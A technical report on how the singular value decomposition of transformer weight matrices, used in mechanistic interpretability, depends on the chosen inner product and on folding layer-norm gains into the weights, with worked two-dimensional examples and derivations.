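# How the Singular Value Decomposition of Transformer Weights Depends on the Inner Product and on Layer-Norm Folding

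## Singular value decomposition as a way to read transformer weights

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. Most of what it learns in training is stored in large matrices of numbers called weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal activity. One of their tools is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, which breaks a matrix into a ranked list of simple pieces. Each piece picks up one direction in the matrix's input and produces one direction in its output, and researchers try to interpret the directions near the top of the list. SVD takes less computation than many of the field's other tools and needs only the weights, with no text or further training.

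The ranking of directions depends on the inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and a transformer allows more than one. Part of the reason is that most of the matrices come after a normalization step with its own learned scaling factors. Researchers can multiply those factors into the weights before decomposing them, which is called "folding", or leave them out, and this choice can change which directions rank highest.

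### The residual stream and the matrices around it

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix W_E supplies a vector of d numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, d is 768. Each layer of the model then adds something to this vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

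Researchers call a matrix a reading matrix if it takes its input from the residual stream, and a writing matrix if its output goes to the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and attention. The MLP computes W_out f(W_in x), where f is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. W_in reads from the stream, W_out writes to it, and the vector between them is typically four times as long as the stream vector. Attention is the only part that moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each with four matrices: W_Q, W_K and W_V, which read from the stream, and W_O, which writes to it. These matrices are narrow. In GPT-2 small, each connects the 768 dimensions of the stream with only 64 dimensions inside the head.

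Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in pairs, so that a head really has two matrices of size d × d:

W_OV = W_O W_V  and  W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The QK matrix determines where a head takes information from. After some rescaling, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j determines how much weight position i gives to position j. The OV matrix determines what the head moves. It multiplies the stream vector at the source position, and the head adds the weighted result to the stream at the destination. In GPT-2 small, both matrices have rank at most 64, despite their size. The OV matrix reads on one side and writes on the other, whereas the QK matrix reads on both, and this difference matters when decomposing them.

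Elhage and colleagues also observed that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If we ignore normalization, we can rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing what the network computes. So there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful, and we need another way to find meaningful directions, for which the SVD is an obvious candidate.

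### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

In GPT-2 and nearly all later models, the stream vector goes through a normalization step before any reading matrix receives it. Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced the original version in *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a vector x with entries x₁, …, x_d,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / s + β

μ = (1/d) Σ x_i,  s = √((1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²)

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and **1** is the vector of all ones. The step subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, and adds a learned bias β. The vector γ of these factors is called the gain. Its entries all start at 1, and training changes each one separately.

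Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that the rescaling did the useful work and the subtraction did little. They dropped the subtraction:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x),  RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ x_i²)

In tests, models with RMSNorm performed about as well as with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster, depending on the model. When the entries of the input x average zero, the two normalizations give the same result, apart from the bias. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives Llama 2 as an example of a model with RMSNorm.

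Both methods place the vector on a sphere of radius √d before applying the gain γ, which stretches the sphere by a different factor along each coordinate. A reading matrix W therefore receives γ ⊙ x̂, where x̂ is the normalized vector, and outputs W D x̂, with D = diag(γ). The gain and the matrix are consecutive linear steps that the checkpoint (the file of saved weights) happens to store separately.

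### The decomposition itself

Any real matrix W of rank r is a sum of r terms of rank one:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

The singular values σ_i are positive and run from largest to smallest. The vectors v_i have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another in the input space, and the u_i have the same two properties in the output space. Together they are the singular directions of W. Applied to a vector x, the sum becomes

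Wx = Σ σ_i (v_iᵀx) u_i

Each term measures how much of x lies along v_i, multiplies that amount by σ_i, and writes the result along u_i. For example, for the matrix that sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, x₁), the first term reads the second coordinate and writes twice its value into the first, and the second term reads the first coordinate and writes it unchanged into the second. Most matrices mix the coordinates, but the SVD finds one coordinate system for the input and another for the output in which any matrix has this form.

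One can build the list greedily. Among all vectors of length 1, find the one that W makes longest. That is v₁, the length of Wv₁ is σ₁, and u₁ is Wv₁ divided by σ₁. Then search again among the vectors orthogonal to v₁, and carry on until W sends everything that remains to zero. The construction makes the v_i orthogonal by fiat, but the u_i need an argument. Tilt v₁ by a small angle θ towards v₂, and the squared length of the output is

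σ₁² cos²θ + σ₂² sin²θ + 2 sin θ cos θ (Wv₁)ᵀ(Wv₂)

Near θ = 0, the last term changes in proportion to θ, while the other two change only in proportion to θ². So if Wv₁ and Wv₂ were not orthogonal, tilting v₁ slightly toward or away from v₂ would make the output longer, and v₁ could not be the input that gives the longest output. The same argument works for every other pair.

The Eckart–Young theorem justifies looking at the top of the list and ignoring the rest. For any k up to r, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W than the sum of the first k terms, whether one measures the error by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) or by the largest singular value of the difference.

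The decomposition is still not fully unique. Flipping the signs of u_i and v_i together leaves the term unchanged, so the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. If two singular values are equal, the matrix determines only the plane that their vectors span, and any rotation within that plane gives an equally valid decomposition. If the values are only close, a little noise in the weights can mix the vectors thoroughly.

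### From singular vectors to lists of words

*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (2022) used SVD to interpret the weights of image-recognition networks. Later that year, Beren Millidge and Sid Black introduced the practice for transformers in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. They reasoned that a network probably stores many of its concepts as directions in the residual stream, and that the directions a weight matrix stretches most are a sensible place to look for them.

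The method computes the SVD of an OV matrix, or of an MLP's W_in or W_out, and keeps the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. Multiplying each vector by the transpose of the embedding matrix, which in GPT-2 also serves as the unembedding, gives a score for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. One then checks whether the highest-scoring tokens have anything in common.

The top tokens for a singular vector often share a theme. Millidge and Black did most of their work on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. In one head in layer 22, the second singular vector's top tokens were about writing, the third and fourth vectors' were about recordings, the fifth and sixth vectors' were about newspapers and journals, and the seventh vector's were about social media. The first vector was usually uninformative because it tended to collect the most common or the rarest words in the vocabulary.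 Some heads gave nothing intelligible. The same procedure never produced a meaningful list from random Gaussian matrices, so the embedding matrix alone cannot account for the clusters.

Millidge and Black judged 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later blocks to be highly interpretable, though their systematic counts covered fewer than 50 directions per matrix. They labelled 960 directions by hand, 40 for the W_in matrix of each of the 24 blocks, accepting a direction when roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one theme. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, with a second prompt to catch invented themes. Both counts showed more interpretable directions in later blocks; in GPT-3's, the share often rose from 40–50% to 80–90%. The counts differed on how interpretability changes down the list. In the hand count it rose after the first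 vector and later fell, while in GPT-3's it stayed roughly level across all 30. Millidge and Black called this a major inconsistency. They also suspected that GPT-3 was biased towards finding meaning.

A coherent list of words is not strong evidence about what a network does with a direction, because an SVD of a table of word counts by document gives coherent lists too, as a reader of the post pointed out. The ablations are better evidence. Millidge and Black removed individual terms from a matrix by subtracting them, W − σ_i u_i v_iᵀ. Removing a term they had labelled "fire" from a head in layer 22 made the word "fire" much less likely, on a prompt that called for it, than removing other terms did. Removing a term labelled "ice" made "fire" more likely. Such edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, though, which they attributed to similar processing in many other layers.

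They had little success with QK matrices. Their explanation was that attention patterns often follow syntax or position (for example, attending to whichever token followed the last occurrence of the current one), in which case a list of tokens would not reveal the meaning.

Two of their stated assumptions affect the geometry. One is that the layer norm can be ignored, so that W_in acts linearly on the residual stream. But the stored W_in acts on the vector after the layer norm's gain has stretched it, so its input singular vectors are directions in the stretched space. Scoring them against the token embeddings treats them as directions in the stream itself.

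The other assumption is that the embedding matrix is approximately orthogonal. Some 50,000 token vectors cannot all be orthogonal to one another in a space of about a thousand dimensions. At most, W_E W_Eᵀ can be close to a multiple of the identity, which would let one go from the residual stream to token scores and back without distortion. Millidge and Black's own results are evidence against this. When they re-embedded the top tokens of a singular vector, the result had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original vector, and a pseudoinverse worked significantly better than the embedding matrix itself.

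*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits single heads and MLPs into several functions along their singular directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The QK matrices also look more promising than they did in 2022, because *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives evidence that a head's singular vectors tend to line up with the features it uses, provided the model represents those features linearly.

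### Largest and orthogonal by what measure?

The first singular direction of a matrix W is the direction x that maximizes the length of Wx relative to the length of x. The second maximizes the same ratio among directions orthogonal to the first. Both definitions depend on an inner product to define lengths and angles, and standard numerical software uses the ordinary dot product of the coordinates it receives. This choice needs more justification for the residual stream than for physical space, because the residual stream's coordinates have no units and each layer-norm gain rescales one of them by whatever factor training produced.

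The default inner product, the dot product on stored coordinates, does have an interpretation. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) note in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that the Frobenius norm of a matrix is the root-mean-square length of its output when the inputs satisfy E[xxᵀ] = I, meaning they are spread evenly over all directions. They add that the activations of real transformers are not spread evenly. This leaves open the question of which inner product should define lengths and angles.

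## How the decomposition depends on the inner product

Statisticians have long known the same problem in principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces a set of measured variables with uncorrelated combinations of them that successively maximize variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). Variance depends on the units of measurement, so the components do too. Suppose we record people's heights in metres and weights in kilograms. The weights vary by tens and the heights by tenths, so the first component is almost purely weight. If we record the same heights in millimetres, they vary by about a hundred, and the first component is almost purely height.

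*Seven confluence principles*, a comparison of methods for assigning charges to atoms in molecules, gives a minimal example of the problem. Replacing one variable C with D = 2C changes the result of PCA on the covariance matrix. It does not change the result of PCA on the correlation matrix, which is equivalent to first dividing each variable by its standard deviation. But dividing by the standard deviation is also a choice of scale, and it removes only the effect of rescaling individual variables, not the effect of mixing them.

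A weight matrix involves this choice twice, once for its input space and once for its output space.

### The weighted SVD

Any inner product on a space of real column vectors has the form ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀGy, where the matrix G, called the metric, is symmetric and positive definite (xᵀGx > 0 for every nonzero x). Setting G = I gives the dot product. A diagonal G with unequal entries weights some coordinates more heavily than others. A nonzero off-diagonal entry Gᵢⱼ makes coordinate axes i and j non-orthogonal.

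Charles Van Loan worked out an SVD for arbitrary metrics in 1976, and *Randomized Algorithms for Generalized Singular Value Decomposition with Application to Sensitivity Analysis* (Saibaba, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders, 2020) restates it in modern notation. Researchers often call it the generalized SVD, but that name also refers to a different method for decomposing two matrices together, so "weighted SVD" is less ambiguous.

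With metrics G_in and G_out, the first singular direction of W is the x that maximizes

‖Wx‖_out / ‖x‖_in = √(xᵀWᵀG_out Wx) / √(xᵀG_in x)

To solve this, substitute z = G_in^(1/2) x, where G_in^(1/2) is the symmetric square root of G_in. The denominator becomes the ordinary length of z. The numerator becomes the ordinary length of W̃z, where

W̃ = G_out^(1/2) W G_in^(−1/2)

So the weighted problem for W is the ordinary problem for W̃. Compute the ordinary SVD W̃ = Σ σ_i p_i q_iᵀ and map the vectors back:

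v_i = G_in^(−1/2) q_i,  u_i = G_out^(−1/2) p_i

The v_i have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another under G_in, because v_iᵀG_in v_j = q_iᵀq_j. The u_i have the same properties under G_out, and W v_i = σ_i u_i as before. Written as a sum, the decomposition is

W = Σ σ_i u_i (G_in v_i)ᵀ

The extra factor G_in in the last bracket is easy to overlook, and it will matter below.

The Eckart–Young theorem also holds for the weighted decomposition. Abdi (2007) notes in *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD) and Generalized Singular Value Decomposition (GSVD)* that this decomposition gives the best low-rank approximation for a weighted squared error. In this report's notation, the sum of the first k terms minimizes the Frobenius norm of G_out^(1/2)(W − X)G_in^(−1/2) over all matrices X of rank k or less. The best approximation therefore depends on the chosen metrics, which is why *SPECTRA* (2026),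 a method for compressing the keys and values that a transformer caches, takes its metric from activations.

A fine-tuning experiment suggests that the choice of inner product matters in practice. In *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted language models by training very few parameters. For each attention matrix, they fixed 16 input and 16 output directions and trained only the 16 × 16 matrix connecting them. To find the directions, they rescaled the average gradient of the loss, took the leading terms of its SVD, and mapped those back. They had to rescale before truncating because rescaling afterwards cannot recover discarded directions. On Qwen2.5-3B, this beat the same procedure without rescaling on all 11 tasks, by 4.78 points on average. Both versions used the same gradients, so the change of inner product is probably the cause, though the hyperparameter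 searches differed somewhat. The experiment tested which directions are useful to train, not whether a person can interpret them.

### A change of basis is a change of metric

Researchers usually specify the metric implicitly, by rescaling or transforming the coordinates and then running an ordinary SVD.

Suppose we describe the input by x′ = Ax, with A invertible. The map from inputs to outputs has not changed, but its matrix has:

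y = Wx = (WA⁻¹)x′

An ordinary SVD of WA⁻¹ compares the length of the output with the ordinary length of x′. In the old coordinates, the squared length of x′ is

x′ᵀx′ = xᵀAᵀAx

which is the squared length of x under the metric AᵀA. So the ordinary SVD of WA⁻¹ solves the weighted problem for W with G_in = AᵀA and G_out = I. Its input vectors q_i, mapped back as v_i = A⁻¹q_i, are orthonormal under AᵀA. If we also change the output coordinates to y′ = By, the same argument gives G_out = BᵀB.

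Conversely, every metric G comes from some change of basis, for example A = G^(1/2). Many changes of basis give the same metric, because (QA)ᵀQA = AᵀA for any orthogonal Q. Saibaba and colleagues can therefore replace the square root with a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix that takes less computation, and get the same decomposition.

### What survives

A rotation of the input coordinates is harmless. If A is orthogonal, then

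(WA⁻¹)(WA⁻¹)ᵀ = W(AᵀA)⁻¹Wᵀ = WWᵀ

and since the singular values are the square roots of the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, they stay the same.

Only an orthogonal A preserves the singular values of every W. If the first row of W is wᵀ and its other rows are zero, its only nonzero singular value is the length of w. The change of basis turns the first row into wᵀA⁻¹, so the singular value becomes the length of A⁻ᵀw. If these two lengths are equal for every w, then A⁻ᵀ preserves length, so it is orthogonal, and so is A.

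A slightly larger set of matrices A preserves the singular directions. If A = cQ with Q orthogonal, every singular value changes by the same factor, and the directions and their order stay the same. No other A preserves the directions for every W, provided W has at least two rows. To see this, suppose A does preserve them for every W, and let a and b be any two orthogonal vectors. Some W has a and b as its top two singular directions, with different singular values. After the change of basis, the singular directions must be orthogonal under G = AᵀA, so aᵀGb = 0. Since b could be any vector orthogonal to a, Ga must be a multiple of a. Every vector is therefore an eigenvector of G. The sum of two eigenvectors with different eigenvalues is not an eigenvector, so all the eigenvalues are equal and G is a multiple of the identity. Hence A is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix.

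Some matrices W keep the same singular directions when the inner product changes. For example, the singular directions of diag(2, 1) are the coordinate axes, and they remain so after we multiply it by diag(1, 3) to get diag(2, 3). But their order reverses, so anyone who looks only at the top direction would now look at the second axis instead of the first.

An invertible change of basis does not change the rank of W, its kernel (the set of inputs that W sends to zero) or its image (the set of outputs it can produce). The vectors in the kernel get new coordinates but remain the same vectors.

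For an invertible W, any basis v₁, …, v_d of the input space, in any order, is the list of singular directions under some pair of metrics, and the singular values can be any decreasing list of positive numbers σ_i. To see this, choose G_in so that the v_i are orthonormal, set u_i = Wv_i / σ_i, and choose G_out so that the u_i are orthonormal. Then Wv_i = σ_i u_i, which is a valid weighted SVD. So a ranking of singular directions is meaningful only to the extent that the choice of metrics is justified.

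### An example with two coordinates

Let W be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It is symmetric, its singular values are 3 and 1, and its top input and output directions both lie at 45° to the first axis. Multiply it on the right by D = diag(3, 1), as one does when folding a layer-norm gain of (3, 1) into the weights. The rows become (6, 1) and (3, 2), and

(WD)ᵀ(WD) = [[45, 12], [12, 5]]

This matrix has eigenvalues 25 ± √544, or about 48.32 and 1.68, so the singular values of WD are about 6.95 and 1.29. The top input direction, the eigenvector for 48.32, lies at 15.5°.

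In the notation above, WD is WA⁻¹ with A = D⁻¹, so the metric on W's input is G_in = D⁻² = diag(1/9, 1). A vector of length 1 under this metric can extend as far as 3 along the first axis but only 1 along the second, which is why the favoured input has turned towards the first axis.

Saibaba and colleagues give general bounds on how far the singular values can move. By their bounds, when G_out = I, each new singular value is at least the old one divided by the square root of G_in's largest eigenvalue, and at most the old one divided by the square root of G_in's smallest eigenvalue. Here, that range is 1 to 3 times the old value. The larger singular value grew by a factor of 2.32 and the smaller by 1.29, so the ratio between them rose from 3 to about 5.4.

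The top output direction has moved as well, from 45° to 29.5°, although we left the output coordinates alone. The output directions are the eigenvectors of

W G_in⁻¹ Wᵀ = WD²Wᵀ = [[37, 20], [20, 13]]

which contains the input metric. Geometrically, W sends the set of inputs of length 1 to an ellipse, and the output singular directions are the axes of that ellipse. A different set of unit-length inputs gives a different ellipse. Anyone who interprets only the output side of a matrix still depends on the metric on its input side.

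Weather forecasters also have to choose an inner product when they use singular vectors to find the small errors in today's measurements that would grow fastest. Their matrix L maps an error now to the resulting error at a later time. Diaconescu and Laprise (2012), in *Singular vectors in atmospheric sciences*, derive the same formula, with one norm for the initial error and another for the final one. They report a comparison of four norms for a single case in December 1994. The initial singular vectors differed greatly. A norm based on the stream function (a description of the wind field) gave small-scale disturbances in the lower and middle atmosphere, an energy norm gave intermediate-scale ones, and a norm based on squared vorticity gave large-scale ones. The final vectors were much more alike.

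One explanation they cite is that, over time, disturbances of any shape evolve towards the direction of greatest sustained growth. A single weight matrix acts only once, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. The forecasters' experience is therefore a good reason to expect the input directions to be sensitive to the metric, but not to expect the output directions to be insensitive to it.

### Activation directions and reading directions

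The top input direction of WD lies at 15.5° in WD's coordinates. To compare it with the 45° direction of W, we have to convert it to W's coordinates. There are two correct ways to do this, and they give different results.

One can see why from a length and a price per unit of length. Switch from metres to centimetres, and the number for the length goes up by a factor of 100 while the number for the price per unit goes down by 100. Their product, the cost, stays the same. Vectors behave in the same two ways. An activation direction v is something the residual stream can contain, so under x′ = Ax it becomes v′ = Av. A reading direction r is a way of measuring the stream: it takes in x and returns the number rᵀx. For that number to stay the same, r must become r′ = A⁻ᵀr, since then

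r′ᵀx′ = rᵀA⁻¹Ax = rᵀx

When A is orthogonal, A⁻ᵀ equals A and the two rules agree, so anyone who only rotates their coordinates can ignore the distinction.

The input vector q₁ of WD is roughly (0.964, 0.267). In the coordinates of WD it has two jobs. It is the input of length 1 that the matrix stretches most, and it is also the measurement in the first term of the sum, σ₁u₁q₁ᵀ. In W's coordinates these jobs belong to different vectors:

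as an activation direction: Dq₁ ≈ (2.891, 0.267), at 5.3°

as a reading direction: D⁻¹q₁ ≈ (0.321, 0.267), at 39.7°

Rescaling moved the input direction that counts as most amplified by 40°, almost onto the first axis, but it moved the reading direction, along which the top term measures the input, by only 5°. In the general formula, the activation directions are the v_i and the reading directions are r_i = G_in v_i, which is why the weighted SVD has an extra factor of G_in.

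Whatever the metrics, every reading direction with a nonzero singular value lies in the row space of W, because r_i = WᵀG_out u_i / σ_i. For an attention head in GPT-2 small, this row space is a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional input space. The activation directions v_i = G_in⁻¹r_i can lie outside that subspace.

Gentile and colleagues describe the input singular vectors of CLIP's attention heads as directions that the head reads from. With a plain SVD there is no need to ask which kind of direction is meant. With any other metric, the answer depends on what one wants to do with the vector:

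- To find which tokens a matrix responds to, compare the token embeddings with r_i. A token embedding is an activation, and r_iᵀe is the amount of it that the i-th term picks up. The dot product v_iᵀe of two activation directions changes with the coordinates and has no such meaning.
- To excite one term and no other, add a multiple of v_i to the stream. Adding r_i would generally excite other terms as well.
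- To block one term at the input, one needs both. Replacing x with x − v_i(r_iᵀx) removes the i-th term exactly and leaves the rest alone.

On the output side, the u_i are activation directions, because the matrix adds them to the residual stream, and the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U are reading directions. So multiplying u_i by W_U is valid in any coordinates, as long as we transform W_U along with everything else.

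Published formulas return different kinds of vectors. The input vectors of Saibaba and colleagues are activation directions. Abdi uses the inverse of G_in where Saibaba and colleagues use G_in, so his input vectors are reading directions. If someone mixes the two conventions, the code will raise no error and the incorrect vectors will look plausible.

Neuroscientists encountered the same distinction when they began to train linear decoders on brain recordings. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* separates the "filters" that combine a brain–computer interface's recording channels from the "patterns" of activity that go with them, and converts one to the other with an inverse transpose. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder can give a large weight to a brain region that carries no relevant signal,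 only to cancel noise that the region shares with another. The study therefore multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data before interpreting them, which amounts to using the inverse covariance as the metric. A transformer's reading directions need the same caution, because a large entry in r_i is not evidence that the stream carries anything meaningful in that coordinate.

### OV and QK matrices

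An OV matrix M reads from and writes to the same stream, so if we change the stream's coordinates throughout the model, both sides change together and M becomes AMA⁻¹. This preserves the eigenvalues: if Mx = λx, then

(AMA⁻¹)(Ax) = AMx = λAx

In the 2×2 example, D⁻¹WD has rows (2, 1/3) and (3, 2). Its eigenvalues are still 3 and 1, but its singular values are now 4.07 and 0.74.

Using eigenvalues to avoid choosing an inner product has two problems. First, eigenvalues are guaranteed to stay the same only if the input and output sides change together. Folding a gain into the input side alone gives WD, whose eigenvalues are 6.65 and 1.35. Second, eigenvalues can miss much of what a head does. If a head reads along r and writes along u, with rᵀu = 0, then its OV matrix urᵀ has only zero eigenvalues, however strong its effect. Eigenvalues are informative about a head that writes back into the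 directions it reads, but a head that moves information from one subspace to another may not affect them at all.

The QK matrix is instead a bilinear form, which takes two stream vectors and returns a number, x_iᵀMx_j. For the attention scores to stay the same under x′ = Ax, M must become A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹. This does not preserve eigenvalues. If M = I and A = D⁻¹, the new matrix is D², and the eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1. The equation Mx = λx makes little sense for a QK matrix, because Mx is a reading direction (a way of measuring the other position's vector) and x is an activation direction.

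The symmetric part (M + Mᵀ)/2 determines the score of any vector with itself. An invertible change of basis can change the eigenvalues of this part, but not how many of them are positive, negative or zero (Sylvester's law of inertia).

According to *The Early History of the SVD*, Eugenio Beltrami was the first to publish the SVD, in an 1873 article meant to familiarize Italian students with bilinear forms. *The Restricted Singular Value Decomposition* (De Moor and Golub, 1991) gives a version with metrics. Applied to a QK matrix M, this version maximizes xᵀMy over pairs of vectors that each have length 1 under G. The solution comes from the ordinary SVD of G^(−1/2) M G^(−1/2), whereas an OV matrix needs G^(1/2) M G^(−1/2), so code written for OV matrices will use the wrong left factor on a QK matrix. De Moor and Golub's version also covers metrics that give some directions zero length, for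 which G^(−1/2) does not exist.

With a single metric G on the stream, and the dot product on any space inside a head or MLP, the cases are:

| Matrix | After x′ = Ax | Matrix to decompose | Survives every invertible A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading matrix W | WA⁻¹ | W G^(−1/2) | rank, kernel, image |
| Writing matrix W | AW | G^(1/2) W | rank, kernel, image |
| OV matrix M | AMA⁻¹ | G^(1/2) M G^(−1/2) | rank, kernel, image, eigenvalues |
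| QK matrix M | A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹ | G^(−1/2) M G^(−1/2) | rank, kernels of M and Mᵀ, signs of the symmetric part's eigenvalues |

### Nearly equal singular values

Like a change of inner product, noise in the weights can change the singular directions, because it can mix those with nearly equal singular values. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1.01, 1) turns the top singular direction by 31.7°, while the same change to diag(3, 1) turns it by 0.3°.

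Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a general bound. If a perturbation E changes W to W + E, the angle θ by which the j-th singular direction turns satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / δ

where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E, and δ is the smaller of σ_{j−1}² − σ_j² and σ_j² − σ_{j+1}² (for the first direction, only the second of these counts). Guarantees of this type need a lot of room. For the classical theorem on symmetric matrices, *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) calculates that keeping the bound below 0.01 takes a gap about 157 times the size of the perturbation. That is a worst-case figure, and most perturbations do less damage.

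Millidge and Black thought near-ties were unlikely to explain their results, because the singular values of the OV matrix they plotted fell off roughly exponentially, with no two especially close. But an exponential fall can still leave small gaps. If 64 values drop tenfold from first to last, neighbours are only about 4% apart, and a perturbation half the size of the gap can rotate a neighbouring pair of singular vectors by 22.5°.

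The directions in the 2×2 example moved because the rescaling was large, not because of this instability. The singular values of W are 3 and 1, a gap wide enough that a small perturbation would barely move the directions. But WD − W has norm 4.47, and putting that into the bound of Yu and colleagues gives sin θ ≤ 11.7, which is no constraint because a sine never exceeds 1. The change is also repeatable, since the angle is always 45° for W and 15.5° for WD.

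Instability and dependence on the metric require different checks. To test for instability, one can keep the metric fixed, add a little noise to the weights and see which singular directions barely change. If several directions mix with one another, one can interpret the subspace they span, which is stable as long as a gap separates their singular values from the rest. This doesn't remove the dependence on the metric, because a new metric can change the subspace too. To test for that dependence, one has to keep the weights fixed and repeat the decomposition under each metric that seems defensible.

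The problems can also compound each other. Multiplying diag(3, 1) by diag(1, 3) gives 3I, so rescaling can make two well-separated singular values equal. Rescaling can also separate equal singular values. If W is orthogonal, its singular values are all 1, and it has no preferred directions under the dot product. Multiplying W on the right by a diagonal matrix D with distinct positive entries gives (WD)ᵀ(WD) = D², so the input singular directions of WD are the coordinate axes, ranked by the entries of D. These directions are clear and stable, but they contain no information about W.

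## Folding layer-norm gains into the weights

The two-coordinate example used an arbitrary gain of (3, 1). In a real transformer, the gains are learned, and the size of folding's effect depends on how unequal they are. Folding must also account for the layer norm's centering, division and bias.

### The algebra

Subtracting the mean of the entries of x amounts to multiplying x by the centering projector P = I − (1/d)**11**ᵀ. The standard deviation of the entries is then s(x) = ‖Px‖/√d, and we can write LayerNorm as

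LayerNorm(x) = DPx / s(x) + β

If a reading matrix W with its own bias b comes next, its output is

W(DPx / s(x) + β) + b = (WDP)x / s(x) + (Wβ + b)

So we can replace W with WDP and b with Wβ + b. The layer norm then only centers x, which is now redundant, and divides by s(x). The same method appears in *further comments*, a page of notes on TransformerLens, an open-source library for loading language models and inspecting their internals. *Further comments* adds that it never makes sense to treat the gain and the matrix as separate objects.

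P is to the right of D because LayerNorm centers before it applies the gain. Code that centers the rows of W and then multiplies by the gain produces WPD, which corresponds to a different network.

The division by s(x) has to stay outside the matrix. Suppose a fixed matrix M satisfied Mx = WDPx / s(x) for every x. Doubling x would double the left side but leave the right side unchanged, because s(x) doubles too. Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm can be treated as an affine map only if the standard deviation is held constant. This is harmless for any one token, because 1/s(x) is a positive number that scales the output without changing its direction. But s(x) varies across tokens, so the singular values of WDP measure how much the matrix amplifies the normalized vector, not the stream vector itself. Adding a vector to the stream in an experiment also changes s(x), which slightly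 rescales the rest of W's input.

In an attention head, the division happens on both sides. Leaving out biases, the score between positions i and j is proportional to

x_iᵀ(P D W_QK D P)x_j / (s(x_i) s(x_j))

Dividing by s(x_i) makes the whole attention pattern of position i sharper or flatter. Dividing by s(x_j) changes position j's score relative to the other positions the head could attend to. An SVD of the QK matrix does not capture either effect.

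### Folding as a change of metric

As in the two-coordinate example, the ordinary SVD of WD is the weighted SVD of W with G_in = D⁻² and G_out = I. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the output of a layer norm lies on an ellipsoid. Without the bias, the output is z = Dx̂, where x̂ is the normalized vector, and the ellipsoid is zᵀD⁻²z = d. So every vector that W can receive has the same length under the folded metric D⁻², while its length under the dot product depends on its direction.

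Conversely, the ordinary SVD of W is the weighted SVD of WD with G_in = D², so leaving the gains unfolded is also a choice of metric.

The effect of folding on the decomposition depends on the relative magnitudes of the gains within one layer norm. If all the gains have the same absolute value, D is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, so folding changes no singular direction, except that a negative gain flips the sign of its coordinate. Anyone who compares a singular vector with token embeddings has to keep track of these flips.

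We can estimate the effect when they differ only a little. Write each gain as c(1 + ε_k), with the ε_k small. A first-order calculation shows that folding turns the i-th input singular direction towards the j-th by an angle of about

(σ_i² + σ_j²) / (σ_i² − σ_j²) × Σ_k ε_k v_ik v_jk

where v_ik is the k-th entry of v_i. If the ε_k are all equal, the sum is zero, because v_i and v_j are orthogonal. If the singular directions are spread evenly over the coordinates, the sum is typically about as large as the standard deviation of the ε_k divided by √d. Take d = 768 and gains that vary by 20%. Two directions whose singular values differ by 4% then mix by about 10°, while two whose singular values differ by a factor of two mix by less than 1°. Mild variation in the gains mostly scrambles neighbours in the list.

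If one gain γ_k is far larger than all the others and column k of W is not negligible, the first term of the SVD of WD is approximately column k of WD with zeros elsewhere. Its input direction is close to the k-th coordinate axis and its output direction is close to that of column k of W, whatever the other columns contain.

### Centering

WD and WDP give the same output on any vector whose entries average zero. Their SVDs can still differ, because the SVD of WD also depends on how WD acts on inputs with a nonzero mean, which a LayerNorm never produces.

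The stored W has the same kind of surplus. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that the output of a LayerNorm never varies along γ⁻¹, the vector with entries 1/γ_k, because γ⁻¹ᵀDx̂ = **1**ᵀx̂ and the entries of x̂ sum to zero. So we could add any multiple of γ⁻¹ to any row of W, and adjust that row's bias to compensate for β, without changing the function the network computes. A large enough multiple would make γ⁻¹ almost exactly the top input singular direction of W.

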